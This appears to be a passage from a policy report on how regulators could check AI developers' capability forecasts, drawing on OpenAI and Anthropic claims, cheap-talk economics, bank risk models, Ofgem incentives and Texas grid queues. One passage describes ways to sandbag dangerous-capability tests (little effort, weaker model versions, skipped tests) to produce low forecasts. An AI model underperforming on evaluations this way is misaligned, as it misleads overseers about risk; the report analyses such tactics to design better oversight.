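Under the second clause, the system must be able to navigate "all interfaces" that a person doing digital work can use, including the mouse, the keyboard and the internet. Models can already do part of this. The Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing presumably had to fill in web forms. But if "all" is read literally, failure on one obscure accounting program could make the claim false, and no public test seems to cover the whole range of interfaces.

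The third clause concerns autonomous work on complex tasks over "hours, days, or even weeks", with the system asking for clarification when it needs to, as a very capable employee would. In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Jack Clark (2026), another Anthropic co-founder, put the best time horizon at about 12 hours. He also cited METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought 100 hours by the end of the year was not unreasonable. Twelve hours seems to satisfy "hours", and 100 would be two and a half working weeks. However, a model only has to succeed at half the tasks of a given length to reach that time horizon, and an employee who failed at half of these assignments would not usually count as very capable.

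The fourth clause requires a model to be able to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. It doesn't specify a level of skill, so it is unclear whether sending one working command to one laboratory robot would be enough or whether the model would have to run a factory.

Anthropic does not appear to claim that powerful AI has arrived. Its IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026, describes a system that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" and run for weeks with little or no human intervention. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* places this system "on the horizon". This description is stricter than the 2025 definition, under which the system only had to match the experts in most disciplines and could ask for help. A model released next spring could meet the 2025 definition but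 not the 2026 one, so a regulator would have to insist on scoring the forecast by its original wording.

By that wording, the prediction in the news post has not come true so far, but it still has a few months to run.

The submission also projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model would require computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts. Officials will find this forecast much easier to check, because they can use permits and satellite images and don't have to judge what a Nobel Prize winner could do. At the earlier example's rate of about 290 megawatts per 100,000 chips, five gigawatts would supply about 1.7 million chips. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000. Newer chips may draw more power, and 2027 isn't over, but the projection looks far too high.

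### How OpenAI declared its first goal met

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, "according to our measurements", it now had its automated research intern. OpenAI defined this as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

The weak point of this definition is "can carry out", which doesn't specify a success rate. A system that finished one three-day task in ten would arguably qualify. OpenAI also set no limit on human direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. This doesn't contradict the claim, since human interns need help too. But those tasks would take a person at most one working day, and the definition is about tasks that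 take a few days.

Much of the other evidence in the post is about how heavily staff used the agents. By mid-August the research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures the work that OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI notes that it had much more computing power.

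The success rates are more relevant, although an AI classifier produced them and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the classifier marked 40 of 100 tasks as successes, 30 as failures and 30 as uncertain, the published rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary.

OpenAI published newer figures on November 18 in a second post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those that would take four to eight hours. This progress was fast, but a month after OpenAI declared the goal met, its agents were failing or needing help on about two-thirds of the longer tasks.

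OpenAI cautioned that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), and such a change could explain some of the rise. The effect could be large, because agents succeeded on their own at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and raised the share of monitoring from 30 to 60 per cent, the overall success rate would rise from 41 to 57 per cent without any improvement in the agents.

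Even so, Infobae reports that 27 of 28 surveyed OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. But the researchers who worked on pre-training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Some of them said they had developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can also contain mistakes that take a lot of human correction. A classifier that checks only for completion could therefore rate the work too highly.

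### Naam's reading of the same data

Naam used OpenAI's September figures to argue that AI research is much harder to automate than benchmarks suggest. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without human help only 86 per cent of the time. He estimated that they reached 80 per cent success on tasks of about 15 minutes. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 80 per cent on tasks of three hours, 12 times as long.

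Naam's November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, put OpenAI's figure at 16 minutes after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. It put Google's at about nine minutes.

Naam's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI research will soon be fully automated, which would require agents to complete many tasks in sequence over weeks or months. It is a weaker objection to the research intern, because OpenAI never said that the intern would work alone. Naam's figure of 16 minutes also depends heavily on the 80 per cent standard. If agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, they probably succeed half the time on tasks of around two hours, so OpenAI could quote two hours and Naam 16 minutes from much the same data.

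The comparison with METR is also rough. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. A researcher may also interrupt an agent because the plan has changed, even though the agent would have finished the job. Still, Naam's figures are more useful to an official who wants to know how far OpenAI can leave its agents unsupervised.

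### The trouble with marking your own forecast

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) observed that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result. A company that judges whether its own forecast came true can settle every doubtful point in its favour without saying anything untrue. This doesn't make OpenAI's announcement false, and the company did publish figures that weakened its own headline. Naam could dispute OpenAI's progress only because it published them.

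A definition written by an outside agency could have reversed the result. The agency might have required agents to complete, without human intervention, at least half of a random sample of tasks that take a skilled researcher two to three days. OpenAI would almost certainly have missed that target in September, given its 35 per cent success rate on much shorter tasks in October. If the agency had allowed any amount of intervention, OpenAI might well have passed.

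Companies can also understate their own progress. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. METR found that the public version "overall understates" how much the company's progress was accelerating. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In early November, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy within weeks. Anthropic had removed much of the evidence from METR's report, which McCandlish defended by saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That may be right, but removing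 the evidence leaves outsiders less able to challenge Anthropic's assessment of itself than OpenAI's.

Neither company gave a probability. When Anthropic says it "expects" powerful AI by early 2027, it could mean a 55 per cent chance or a 95 per cent chance. A goal is even less informative, because a company can sensibly pursue one it has only a one-in-four chance of achieving. An agency deciding whether to hire testers two years ahead would want to know how likely the company thinks the outcome is.

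The companies also have some control over the outcome, OpenAI more than Anthropic. OpenAI could give its agents more computing power, change the work it assigned to them and choose the day of the announcement, so its prediction of a research intern was closer to a plan than a forecast. Anthropic's prediction covered powerful AI from any developer, but Anthropic is one of the few companies that could build it. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reads the company's prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan. Anthropic can also slow down, as it did when it delayed its next main training run by at least six weeks. If powerful AI arrives in autumn 2027, Anthropic could reasonably say that the technology would have arrived on time without such delays, and that claim would be hard to disprove.

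OpenAI's second goal has the same problems, but there is still time to fix them. The company describes the automated AI researcher as a system that can "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment". Codex arguably does this already, since one researcher told OpenAI that an idea for GPT-6.2 Astra started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. If officials want to learn from the March 2028 date, they should agree on a test with OpenAI well before then and have someone else run it.

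### Whether officials used the predictions

There seems to be no public evidence that any official relied on either company's dates. The closest evidence is Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published after the White House released the plan, which said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission. It mentioned Anthropic's requests for faster permits for data centres and energy projects and for wider use of AI in government. The company did not say that the White House had accepted its date for powerful AI, and officials could have wanted more data centres whatever they thought of that date.

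Anthropic had asked the government to build up its capacity to test powerful AI before such AI arrived. CAISI's small budget suggests that the government did not plan around the predicted date.

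## What a developer gains by forecasting high or low

Developers can have reasons to forecast too high or too low, often both at the same time. Which way a company leans depends mostly on who reads the forecast and how they use it. Officials start at a disadvantage because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, developers keep much of what they learn from internal tests private.

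### Reasons to forecast high

The most obvious reason to forecast high is to raise money. Frontier developers buy chips long before they earn anything from the models, and investors who expect a big improvement next year will pay more for a share of the company today. High forecasts also help with recruitment, since many researchers want to work where the next breakthrough happens. Government agencies also choose suppliers partly on promises. A company whose current model falls slightly short of what an agency needs can still win a five-year contract if it persuades the agency that its next model will be good enough.

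A high forecast can also change policy. If officials believe that the next generation of models will matter for national defence, they have a stronger reason to stop foreign competitors from buying advanced chips. They may also introduce safety rules that a large company can afford more easily than a small one. A rule that costs $20 million a year to follow takes 0.1 per cent of a company's revenue if it earns $20 billion, but 10 per cent if it earns $200 million. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) warns that requiring companies to prove that their models comply may keep newcomers out and strengthen the largest firms. A company that asks for strict rules may still be sincere, since one that expected dangerous models would ask for them too.

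### Reasons to forecast low

Safeguards cost money and can delay a training run, so a company gains from a low forecast if the forecast determines when the safeguards must be in place. A low forecast may also keep a model outside a law. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need to know a model's compute and capabilities to establish that a law covers it, but can't demand this information until they have established coverage. The problem is worst for models that a company uses only internally, because no customers, outside researchers or competitors can notice that the models are more capable than the company said.

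A company may also forecast low to calm the public or hide a lead. If rivals learn that it expects a large advance in capability, they may spend more or develop their own models faster, and even a confidential filing could leak.

A company can forecast low without reporting a false number. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways to underperform deliberately on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as making little effort, giving outsiders a weaker version of the model, or not running the relevant tests at all. The same methods would work on the smaller models used to make a forecast. In the filing described earlier, Krajewski and colleagues' formula predicts 59 per cent from the smaller models' scores of 30 and 45 per cent. If the company had given the smaller models poor tools and they had scored 25 and 36 per cent, the formula would predict 47 per cent, and an official who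 redid the calculation would find no error.

### One developer under three rules

Suppose a developer believes there is a 20 per cent chance that its next model will be able to break into well-defended computer networks. The table shows what it would gain by reporting a higher or lower figure under three rules.

| What officials do with the forecast | What the developer gains by misstating it | Forecast that pays best |
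|---|---|---|
| Use it only to schedule testers | Very little | 20 per cent |
| Require $50 million of extra security before training if the forecast is 10 per cent or more | $50 million, if it forecasts lower | 9 per cent |
| Give a faster grid connection, worth $50 million, if the forecast is 30 per cent or more | $50 million, if it forecasts higher | 30 per cent |

The model and the evidence are the same in all three rows, and the forecasts differ only because the company's incentives do. An official who received a forecast of 9 per cent under one rule and 30 per cent under another might wrongly conclude that the company had changed its mind.

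Even the rule in the first row leaves a developer some motive to forecast high or low, because the forecast might leak to investors or influence later policy. But the developer also has a reason to forecast honestly, since testers who are ready on time are less likely to delay its release.

Officials could try to make the motives for forecasting high and low cancel out by attaching the security requirement and the grid connection to the same forecast. If both took effect at 20 per cent, the developer would gain $50 million and lose $50 million by forecasting at least that much. But the two amounts would rarely match, and officials wouldn't know how much either was worth to the company. A developer could also make separate forecasts, a high one for "helping defenders find software flaws" and a low one for "helping attackers" to do so. Officials should be suspicious of that combination, because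 both tasks require much the same skill.

### Why costless statements become vague

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a well-informed person uses cheap talk to advise someone whose decision will affect them both, the adviser will, in effect, reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The further apart the two people's interests are, the fewer ranges there can be, and the less the listener learns.

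An example adapted from lecture notes by the economist Alexander Wolitzky (*Lecture 4*, 2024) shows why. Suppose an official thinks the next model is equally likely to get any score from 0 to 100 on a test, and prepares for the score she expects on average. The company knows what the score will be but wants her to prepare for a score 10 points higher, perhaps because her preparations include buying its products. If she believed every forecast, a company expecting 50 would say 60. She would learn to subtract 10, the company would start saying 70, and soon she could learn nothing from its forecasts.

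The company can, however, credibly choose between two statements, "below 30" and "above 30". The official then prepares for the middle of the stated range, 15 or 65. A company that expects 20 wants her to prepare for 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "below 30". A company that expects 50 wants her to prepare for 60, which is closer to 65, so it truthfully says "above 30". A company that expects exactly 30 wants her to prepare for 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so the dividing line has to be at 30.

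If the company wants the regulator to prepare for a score only 5 points higher than it expects, it can credibly tell her which of three ranges its forecast falls in, divided at about 13 and 47. If it wants her to prepare for a score at least 25 points higher, she learns nothing about its forecast from its report.

A vague forecast may therefore be all that a company can credibly say, given what it stands to gain, rather than the result of careless work. The ranges are also narrower at the end that the company would rather not report, so officials learn more from a low forecast if it comes from a company that profits from high ones. Crawford and Sobel also found that, before the adviser knows the facts, both sides would be better off with the most informative ranges possible. So a developer might agree to checks on its forecasts before it knows how its next model will turn out.

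People don't follow the theory exactly. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* reports a laboratory test in which messages became less informative as the participants' interests diverged, but their behaviour did not closely match the most informative outcome the theory allows. A capability forecast is also not pure cheap talk, because officials can eventually test the model.

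Another of Wolitzky's examples suggests that officials would do better to ask developers to compare risks. A seller with two products always wants to make a sale, so a buyer has no reason to believe a claim that both are excellent. But the buyer can believe the seller about which one is better, because the seller doesn't mind which one the buyer chooses. In the same way, a developer that wants to look harmless may still answer honestly if asked whether its next model is more likely to cross its cyber threshold or its biological one. A testing agency with one free team could use that answer to decide which risk to test for. The answer would be less reliable if the safeguards for one threshold cost much more than those for the other.

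### Evidence of bias

Critics often describe AI executives' forecasts as promotion. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, found no clear successes among five predictions and concluded that such forecasts are "marketing". Five predictions chosen by a critic are weak evidence, but promotion is a plausible motive.

A single failed forecast is weak evidence of bias. *2025 in AI predictions*, a post that scores public forecasts, includes one by Aidan McLau, an OpenAI researcher, who gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. None did, but well-calibrated 60 per cent forecasts fail four times in ten.

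Company leaders tend to expect rapid progress. According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030 at about 50 per cent, while Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, puts it at about 28 per cent. Self-interest could explain the difference, but so could inside knowledge, in which case the independent forecasts may be too low. People who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to run AI companies.

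There is also some evidence of understatement. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the company's acceleration, although METR was comparing accounts of existing progress rather than forecasts. Nobody appears to have published a scored record of the forecasts that developers make privately before training, so we don't know whether those forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Executives' public statements are a poor guide because they are for a different audience.

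Banking offers much better evidence of what companies do when a regulator relies on their own predictions. From 2007, large German banks could calculate how much capital they needed using their own estimates of each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and a higher estimate meant the bank needed more of it. Supervisors approved the banks' models gradually, so for several years a bank's estimates affected its capital requirement for some loans but not others.

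Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared banks' estimates of default risk for the same borrower in the same year and found them 22 to 29 per cent lower where they affected capital requirements. The bias was greatest among banks with the most to gain, such as those short of capital. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests they knew the loans were risky. If the rules had used actual default rates instead of the estimates, the banks would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 per cent.

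This may not have been fraud. Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimate when an existing loan moved to the new system. The problem was concentrated in new loans, and they think the rule made the banks' models worse by changing the banks' incentives. Something similar could happen at an AI company without anyone deciding to mislead. If three curves fit the smaller models' scores about equally well and choosing the lowest saves the company $50 million, staff may find good reasons to prefer it every time.

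### Comparing audiences and companies

Regulators can catch a biased forecast by comparing it with what the developer tells other people. A developer might want officials to expect little of its next model and investors to expect a lot. If it told a regulator that the model had a 5 per cent chance of being able to break into company networks unaided, but told investors that it expected to sell automated break-in testing next spring, it would have to explain the difference. Wolitzky notes that a single public message can be more credible than private ones when the speaker wants one audience to overestimate and the other to underestimate.

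It also helps if lying to one of the audiences carries a penalty. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a second channel to Crawford and Sobel's model, in which misreporting is penalized. Statements to investors are such a channel, because a company that misleads investors may face penalties.

But investors often get vague statements too. Anthropic's prospectus places its very capable future system "on the horizon", which is consistent with almost any forecast it might give a regulator. Board papers would be more useful because directors need actual figures to approve a budget, but officials would need a legal right to see those papers. Some differences will have innocent explanations, such as a board paper being three months newer than the filing. A company can also pass the comparison by giving everyone the same inflated forecast.

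Comparing developers' forecasts can reveal a bias that one company repeats to every audience. In *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, Plosser and Santos studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower and each estimates the loan's risk. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially for large, risky and opaque loans. According to an earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, banks' average estimates of the chance of default could differ by as much as a percentage point.

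The comparison works because the banks are all estimating the same thing. AI developers usually forecast their own models, so one company's forecast of 40 per cent and another's of 70 may both be honest. Officials could fix this by asking every developer the same question, such as what the best score by any company's model will be on a fixed test next December. A company that always gives the lowest answer probably forecasts too low in its own filing as well. However, if companies share a motive to forecast low, they might all be too low.

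### Banking's internal-use rule

Banking supervisors also prohibit estimates made only for them. The Basel Committee, the international group that writes banking standards, explains in *The IRB Use Test* (2006) that a bank's risk estimates must "play an essential role" in its own lending and management decisions. Otherwise the bank would have an incentive to minimize its capital requirement and little reason to keep the estimates accurate. The bank may use somewhat different figures internally but must document the differences and show that they are reasonable.

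An AI developer could support the forecast in its filing by showing that it had used the forecast to make real decisions, such as setting the budget for the training run, reserving chips for future customers or choosing a release date. If the company predicted a model with modest capabilities but had reserved enough chips for a tenfold increase in customers, officials would have good reason to doubt the filing.

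In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years before a supervisor would approve the model, but this requirement was not enough to keep the estimates from being too low. A bank can use a model for many routine decisions and still rely on other information when it sets the interest rate.

The rule may be even weaker for forecasts of the capabilities that worry officials most. A developer needs an accurate forecast of how well its next model will write code, because it plans to sell that ability. It may not base any commercial decision on the chance that the model will help someone build a biological weapon, so it would have little internal pressure to get that forecast right. Officials could ask whether the developer had used the forecast to decide how much to spend on security, but a developer that wanted to save money on security would have the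 same reason to forecast low in its internal planning as in its report to regulators.

### Scoring past forecasts

Officials can also compare a developer's forecasts with what happened. Suppose a developer gives a 20 per cent chance to each of six thresholds, and its models cross four of them. If the outcomes are independent and 20 per cent was right each time, the chance of at least four crossings is about 1.7 per cent.

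This result is a good reason to examine how the developer made its forecasts, but not enough to punish it. The developer may have made an honest mistake or been unlucky, so the result doesn't mean there is a 98.3 per cent chance that it was dishonest. If officials scored 30 sets of truthful forecasts like this one, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would look this bad.

The outcomes are probably correlated, because one improvement in training can make a model better at several dangerous tasks at once, and this makes the test much weaker. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance of a breakthrough. With it, the chance of crossing each threshold is 65 per cent, and without it, 5 per cent. The overall chance for each threshold is still 20 per cent (0.25 × 65 + 0.75 × 5), but the chance of crossing at least four of the six is now about 16 per cent, even if the developer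 forecast honestly. If the models always crossed either all six thresholds or none, that chance would be 20 per cent.

Officials could partly solve this by asking developers for the chance of several crossings together. A developer that foresaw a possible breakthrough would put the chance of four or more crossings at about 16 per cent, while one that had ignored the possibility would put it at 2 per cent. Officials should also avoid counting six results from one model as six separate tests of a developer's honesty.

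A count of successes alone is even less informative. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Publishing the failures is admirable, but a forecaster can improve this kind of record by making easier predictions.

A better method is to score each probability by its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 20 per cent, a developer that says so gets an average score of 0.16, and one that says 5 per cent gets 0.1825. Honesty gives the best average score, but that alone won't outweigh $50 million of security costs. The score will change a company's behaviour only if something valuable depends on it, such as a payment for accuracy or fewer inspections.

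Banks have a similar problem with loans that rarely default, because there are too few defaults to test their estimates well. The Basel Committee's current guidance, *Credit risk* (2026), allows the upper bound of an estimate to be used when the estimate itself is too unreliable. An AI regulator could do the same. If a developer put the chance of crossing a threshold at between 5 and 25 per cent, the regulator would base the safeguards on 25. A vague forecast would then lead to stricter safeguards than a precise one, although the developer could respond by claiming more precision than it had.

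### When developers stop writing forecasts down

All these checks give a company a reason to keep fewer records. Suppose a researcher writes a memo estimating a 30 per cent chance that the next model will cross the biological threshold. If the model does cross it, the memo could help a regulator or a court establish that the company knew of the danger. Without the memo, the company could say that the result was a surprise. Its lawyers might reasonably advise staff to discuss such estimates only in person.

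The company could also avoid learning what its models might be able to do. Crawford and Sobel assumed that the adviser already knows the facts, but *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) considers an adviser who must first spend resources to learn them. A developer in that position might decide not to test its smaller models for dangerous abilities, because the tests cost money and the results could only bring extra duties. It could then truthfully tell officials that it had no forecast. This would be worse than a biased forecast, because the company's own safety staff would also know less.

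Developers would probably still forecast commercial abilities, since no sensible company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run without some idea of what it would get. They would be most likely to stop making forecasts about danger, and those are the forecasts officials need most.

Mulani and Whittlestone suggest that protection from liability could conceivably help. ARI's proposal for records of automated research would penalize a developer that fails to keep the required records and protect one that finds and corrects its own errors in good faith. The same rule could apply to forecasts. But a duty to keep records doesn't help if staff never make any, so the law would also have to require a forecast before each large run, even if the honest forecast was "between 5 and 60 per cent". Officials could compare the forecast with the company's security and testing plans,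 which it can't easily avoid writing down because many people have to carry them out.

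## How energy regulators deal with inflated forecasts

Energy regulators often have to rely on companies' own projections, and the companies often gain by projecting too much. Britain's regulator, Ofgem, paid gas and electricity networks slightly more if their spending forecasts proved accurate. Texas, where data-centre developers have asked for far more power than they are likely to use, requires deposits, disclosures and evidence that a project is real.

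### Ofgem's payments for accurate forecasts

The companies that run Britain's gas pipes and power lines face little competition, so Ofgem limits what they can charge. Every few years it sets an allowance for each company's spending. A company that spends less keeps part of the saving, and customers get the rest. But the company knows far better than Ofgem what the work will cost. If an inflated forecast wins it a larger allowance, it can spend less than the allowance without becoming more efficient.

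Ofgem's answer in the price controls of the 2010s was the Information Quality Incentive, which gave each company a payoff of

I(f) + s(f) × (A(f) − x)

Here f is the company's forecast and x is what it actually spends. A is the allowance, s is the share of any saving that the company keeps (or of any overspend that it bears), and I is a fixed payment, which can be negative. A, s and I all depend on the forecast. Ofgem set its own estimate of the company's costs, the baseline, at 100 and expressed all the amounts relative to it.

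Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a set of workshop slides, contains the full matrix for transmission networks. A company that forecast 100 got an allowance of 100 and a fixed payment of 2.5, and kept 50 per cent of any saving. A company that forecast 110 got a larger allowance of 102.5 but a smaller fixed payment of about 1.19, and kept only about 47.5 per cent of any saving.

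Suppose a company expects to spend 110. If it says so and is right, its payoff is 1.19 + 0.475 × (102.5 − 110), or about −2.4. If it forecasts 100, it gets 2.5 + 0.5 × (100 − 110), which is −2.5. If it forecasts 120, the allowance rises to 105, but the fixed payment falls to −0.25 and the share to 45 per cent, so the payoff is again −2.5. The company loses money in all three cases because it costs more to run than Ofgem thinks it should, but it loses least by telling the truth. The same is true for companies that spend 100 or 120:

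| Actual spending | Payoff if it forecast 100 | Payoff if it forecast 110 | Payoff if it forecast 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **2.50** | 2.38 | 2.00 |
| 110 | −2.50 | **−2.38** | −2.50 |
| 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | **−7.00** |

In each row, the payoff is highest where the forecast matches the spending. Payoffs fall steeply from the top row to the bottom, so the company also has a reason to cut costs after it has made its forecast.

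Throughout the payoff matrix, a forecast that misses by d points costs the company 0.00125 × d², so a miss of 10 points costs 0.125 and a miss of 20 costs 0.5. Probability forecasts can be scored the same way, by their squared distance from the outcome. Ofgem could apply the penalty without knowing the true cost in advance or proving that anyone had lied.

### Why the forecasts were still too high

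By 2018, most of these price controls were more than half over, and the companies' forecasts had been systematically higher than what they now expected to spend. The gap ranged from 1 to 23 per cent across groups of companies. Ofgem accepted that some of it might come from real efficiency improvements. A company that forecasts costs of £100 million and spends £85 million may have exaggerated its costs or found a cheaper way to work, and its accounts look the same either way.

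One likely reason for the high forecasts is that the penalty for them was small. In Ofgem's example, a gas distribution company that forecasts £105 million and spends £85 million gets a reward only £0.3 million lower than if it had forecast £85 million.

The matrix also rewards a company for forecasting honestly only if its forecast doesn't affect the baseline. Suppose a company expects to spend £1 billion and Ofgem's baseline is also £1 billion. Under the transmission matrix, a forecast of £1.1 billion costs the company £1.25 million. But if the high forecast persuades Ofgem to raise its baseline by just 1 per cent, the company ends up about £4 million better off than if it had been honest. Ofgem wanted to make the incentive less sensitive to the influence of companies' forecasts, but any regulator that learns about an industry mainly from its companies will have this problem.

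The scheme was also hard to follow. A company's allowance rose by 25p for every extra pound it forecast, which seems to reward exaggeration, but the fixed payment fell by enough to cancel the gain. Ofgem showed that it could drop the 25p rule and produce the same payoffs with less confusion. The confusion matters because a payment can't improve forecasts if the managers who write them don't understand how it works.

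Ofgem considered a steeper matrix, under which the gas company in its example would have lost £2 million instead of £0.3 million. But a steeper matrix is also harsher on honest companies if the baseline is wrong. A company that truthfully forecast 110 would have lost 4 points rather than 2.4.

Ofwat, the water regulator, used another option, letting companies keep more of their savings if they forecast low costs. A company that spent 90 would gain 6.5 if it had forecast 80, but only 5 if it had forecast 100. This encourages ambitious forecasts rather than accurate ones, so it suits a regulator that worries only about high forecasts. It would be a bad choice for one that worries about low forecasts of danger.

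For the price controls that began in April 2021, Ofgem replaced the Information Quality Incentive with two other mechanisms. According to the trade magazine Utility Week, one tied a company's share of savings to Ofgem's confidence in the approved costs. The other, the Business Plan Incentive, offered rewards and penalties of up to 2 per cent of baseline spending. Ofgem's slides illustrate the first with a £1 billion plan, of which Ofgem can estimate £600 million independently. Ofgem might let the company keep half of any saving on that part and nothing on the rest, for an average share of 30 per cent across the plan. A company then gains less from exaggerating the costs that Ofgem can't check.

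Companies still ask for more than they get. The consultancy Oxera (2025) calculates that Ofgem allowed 84 per cent of the baseline spending that networks requested in the 2021 round and 85 per cent in the round it settled in December 2025. These figures suggest that the new incentives have not ended the bargaining, though they don't prove that the requests were inflated, because Ofgem may be too strict.

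### The queue for power in Texas

Data-centre developers in Texas apply for a grid connection years before they need the power. In June 2026, applications from large users totalled 438 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By late July the total was 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres (POWER, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The highest demand ever recorded on the grid is about 91 gigawatts, less than a fifth of the July total.

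Data centre developers have good reasons to request more power than they need, because a place in the grid connection queue is valuable and an application costs little compared with a data centre. A developer that needs 500 megawatts might apply at three sites and build at whichever one gets power first, so the queue would include 1,500 megawatts for that one project. If the grid operator builds for all three sites, other customers may have to pay for lines that nobody uses.

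State officials doubt that all the load in the queue will arrive. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). The head of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had said in April that he expected less growth than the forecast showed.

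In its first attempt to sort the applications, ERCOT plans to study the most advanced projects together in a group called Batch Zero. According to preliminary figures in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026), the group includes 362 projects totaling 191.8 gigawatts and excludes 373 projects totaling more than 300 gigawatts. The excluded projects may include real ones that applied too late or lacked the necessary studies, so these figures don't measure speculation. Nobody appears to have published a count of duplicate applications.

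### Fees, deposits and disclosures

Texas passed a law to deal with these problems in 2025. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), usually called Senate Bill 6, directs the Public Utility Commission to set standards for new or expanded sites above 75 megawatts. A developer must:

- pay at least $100,000 for an initial study
- show that it controls the site, for example through a lease
- make a financial commitment towards the new transmission lines it needs, such as a deposit for each megawatt
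- disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas

Under the last duty, a second request counts if it is substantially similar to the first and its approval would lead the developer to materially change, delay or withdraw the first. A developer that has applied twice therefore has to disclose this if it wants only one data centre, but not if it wants both. The developer may withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details, and the utility may share the information only with the commission and ERCOT. An earlier version of the bill covered duplicate requests "inside or outside" the state, but the final law covers only those in Texas, so a developer doesn't have to disclose that it has also applied in Ohio.

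Deposits indicate how likely a developer is to build, which it might not admit if asked. To enter Batch Zero, a developer had to put up $50,000 per megawatt in July 2026, or $25 million for a 500-megawatt site. If withdrawing meant losing the whole deposit, a developer with a 90 per cent chance of building would expect to lose $2.5 million, and one with a 10 per cent chance would expect to lose $22.5 million. Many developers with such a low chance would not apply, and officials would not have to ask anyone for a probability.

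Senate Bill 6 weakens this effect because it requires per-megawatt deposits to be refunded when a developer withdraws, minus anything the developer owes. If the full deposit is refunded, the developer loses only the interest on it, which at 8 per cent is $2 million a year on the $25 million deposit for a 500-megawatt site. Two spare applications would therefore cost about $4 million a year rather than $50 million in lost deposits, and a developer might well pay $4 million to improve its chances of getting power early.

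The commission's proposed standards would become stricter after the study. According to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, a developer would have to sign a final agreement within 30 days of the study's completion and pay a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt. The earlier deposit would count towards the fee. This would discourage developers from keeping spare applications after the study, but the grid's engineers would already have spent time on them.

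A non-refundable fee also penalizes an honest developer whose customer pulls out, and a large company can bear the loss more easily than a small one. Even so, data-centre representatives generally supported stronger entry and payment requirements at a state Senate hearing in July, POWER reported. Serious developers lose time when speculative applications fill the queue.

### The audit of August 2026

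On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection and paused new connections until it was complete. He did so partly because some developers had not answered an earlier state survey about their water and power use.

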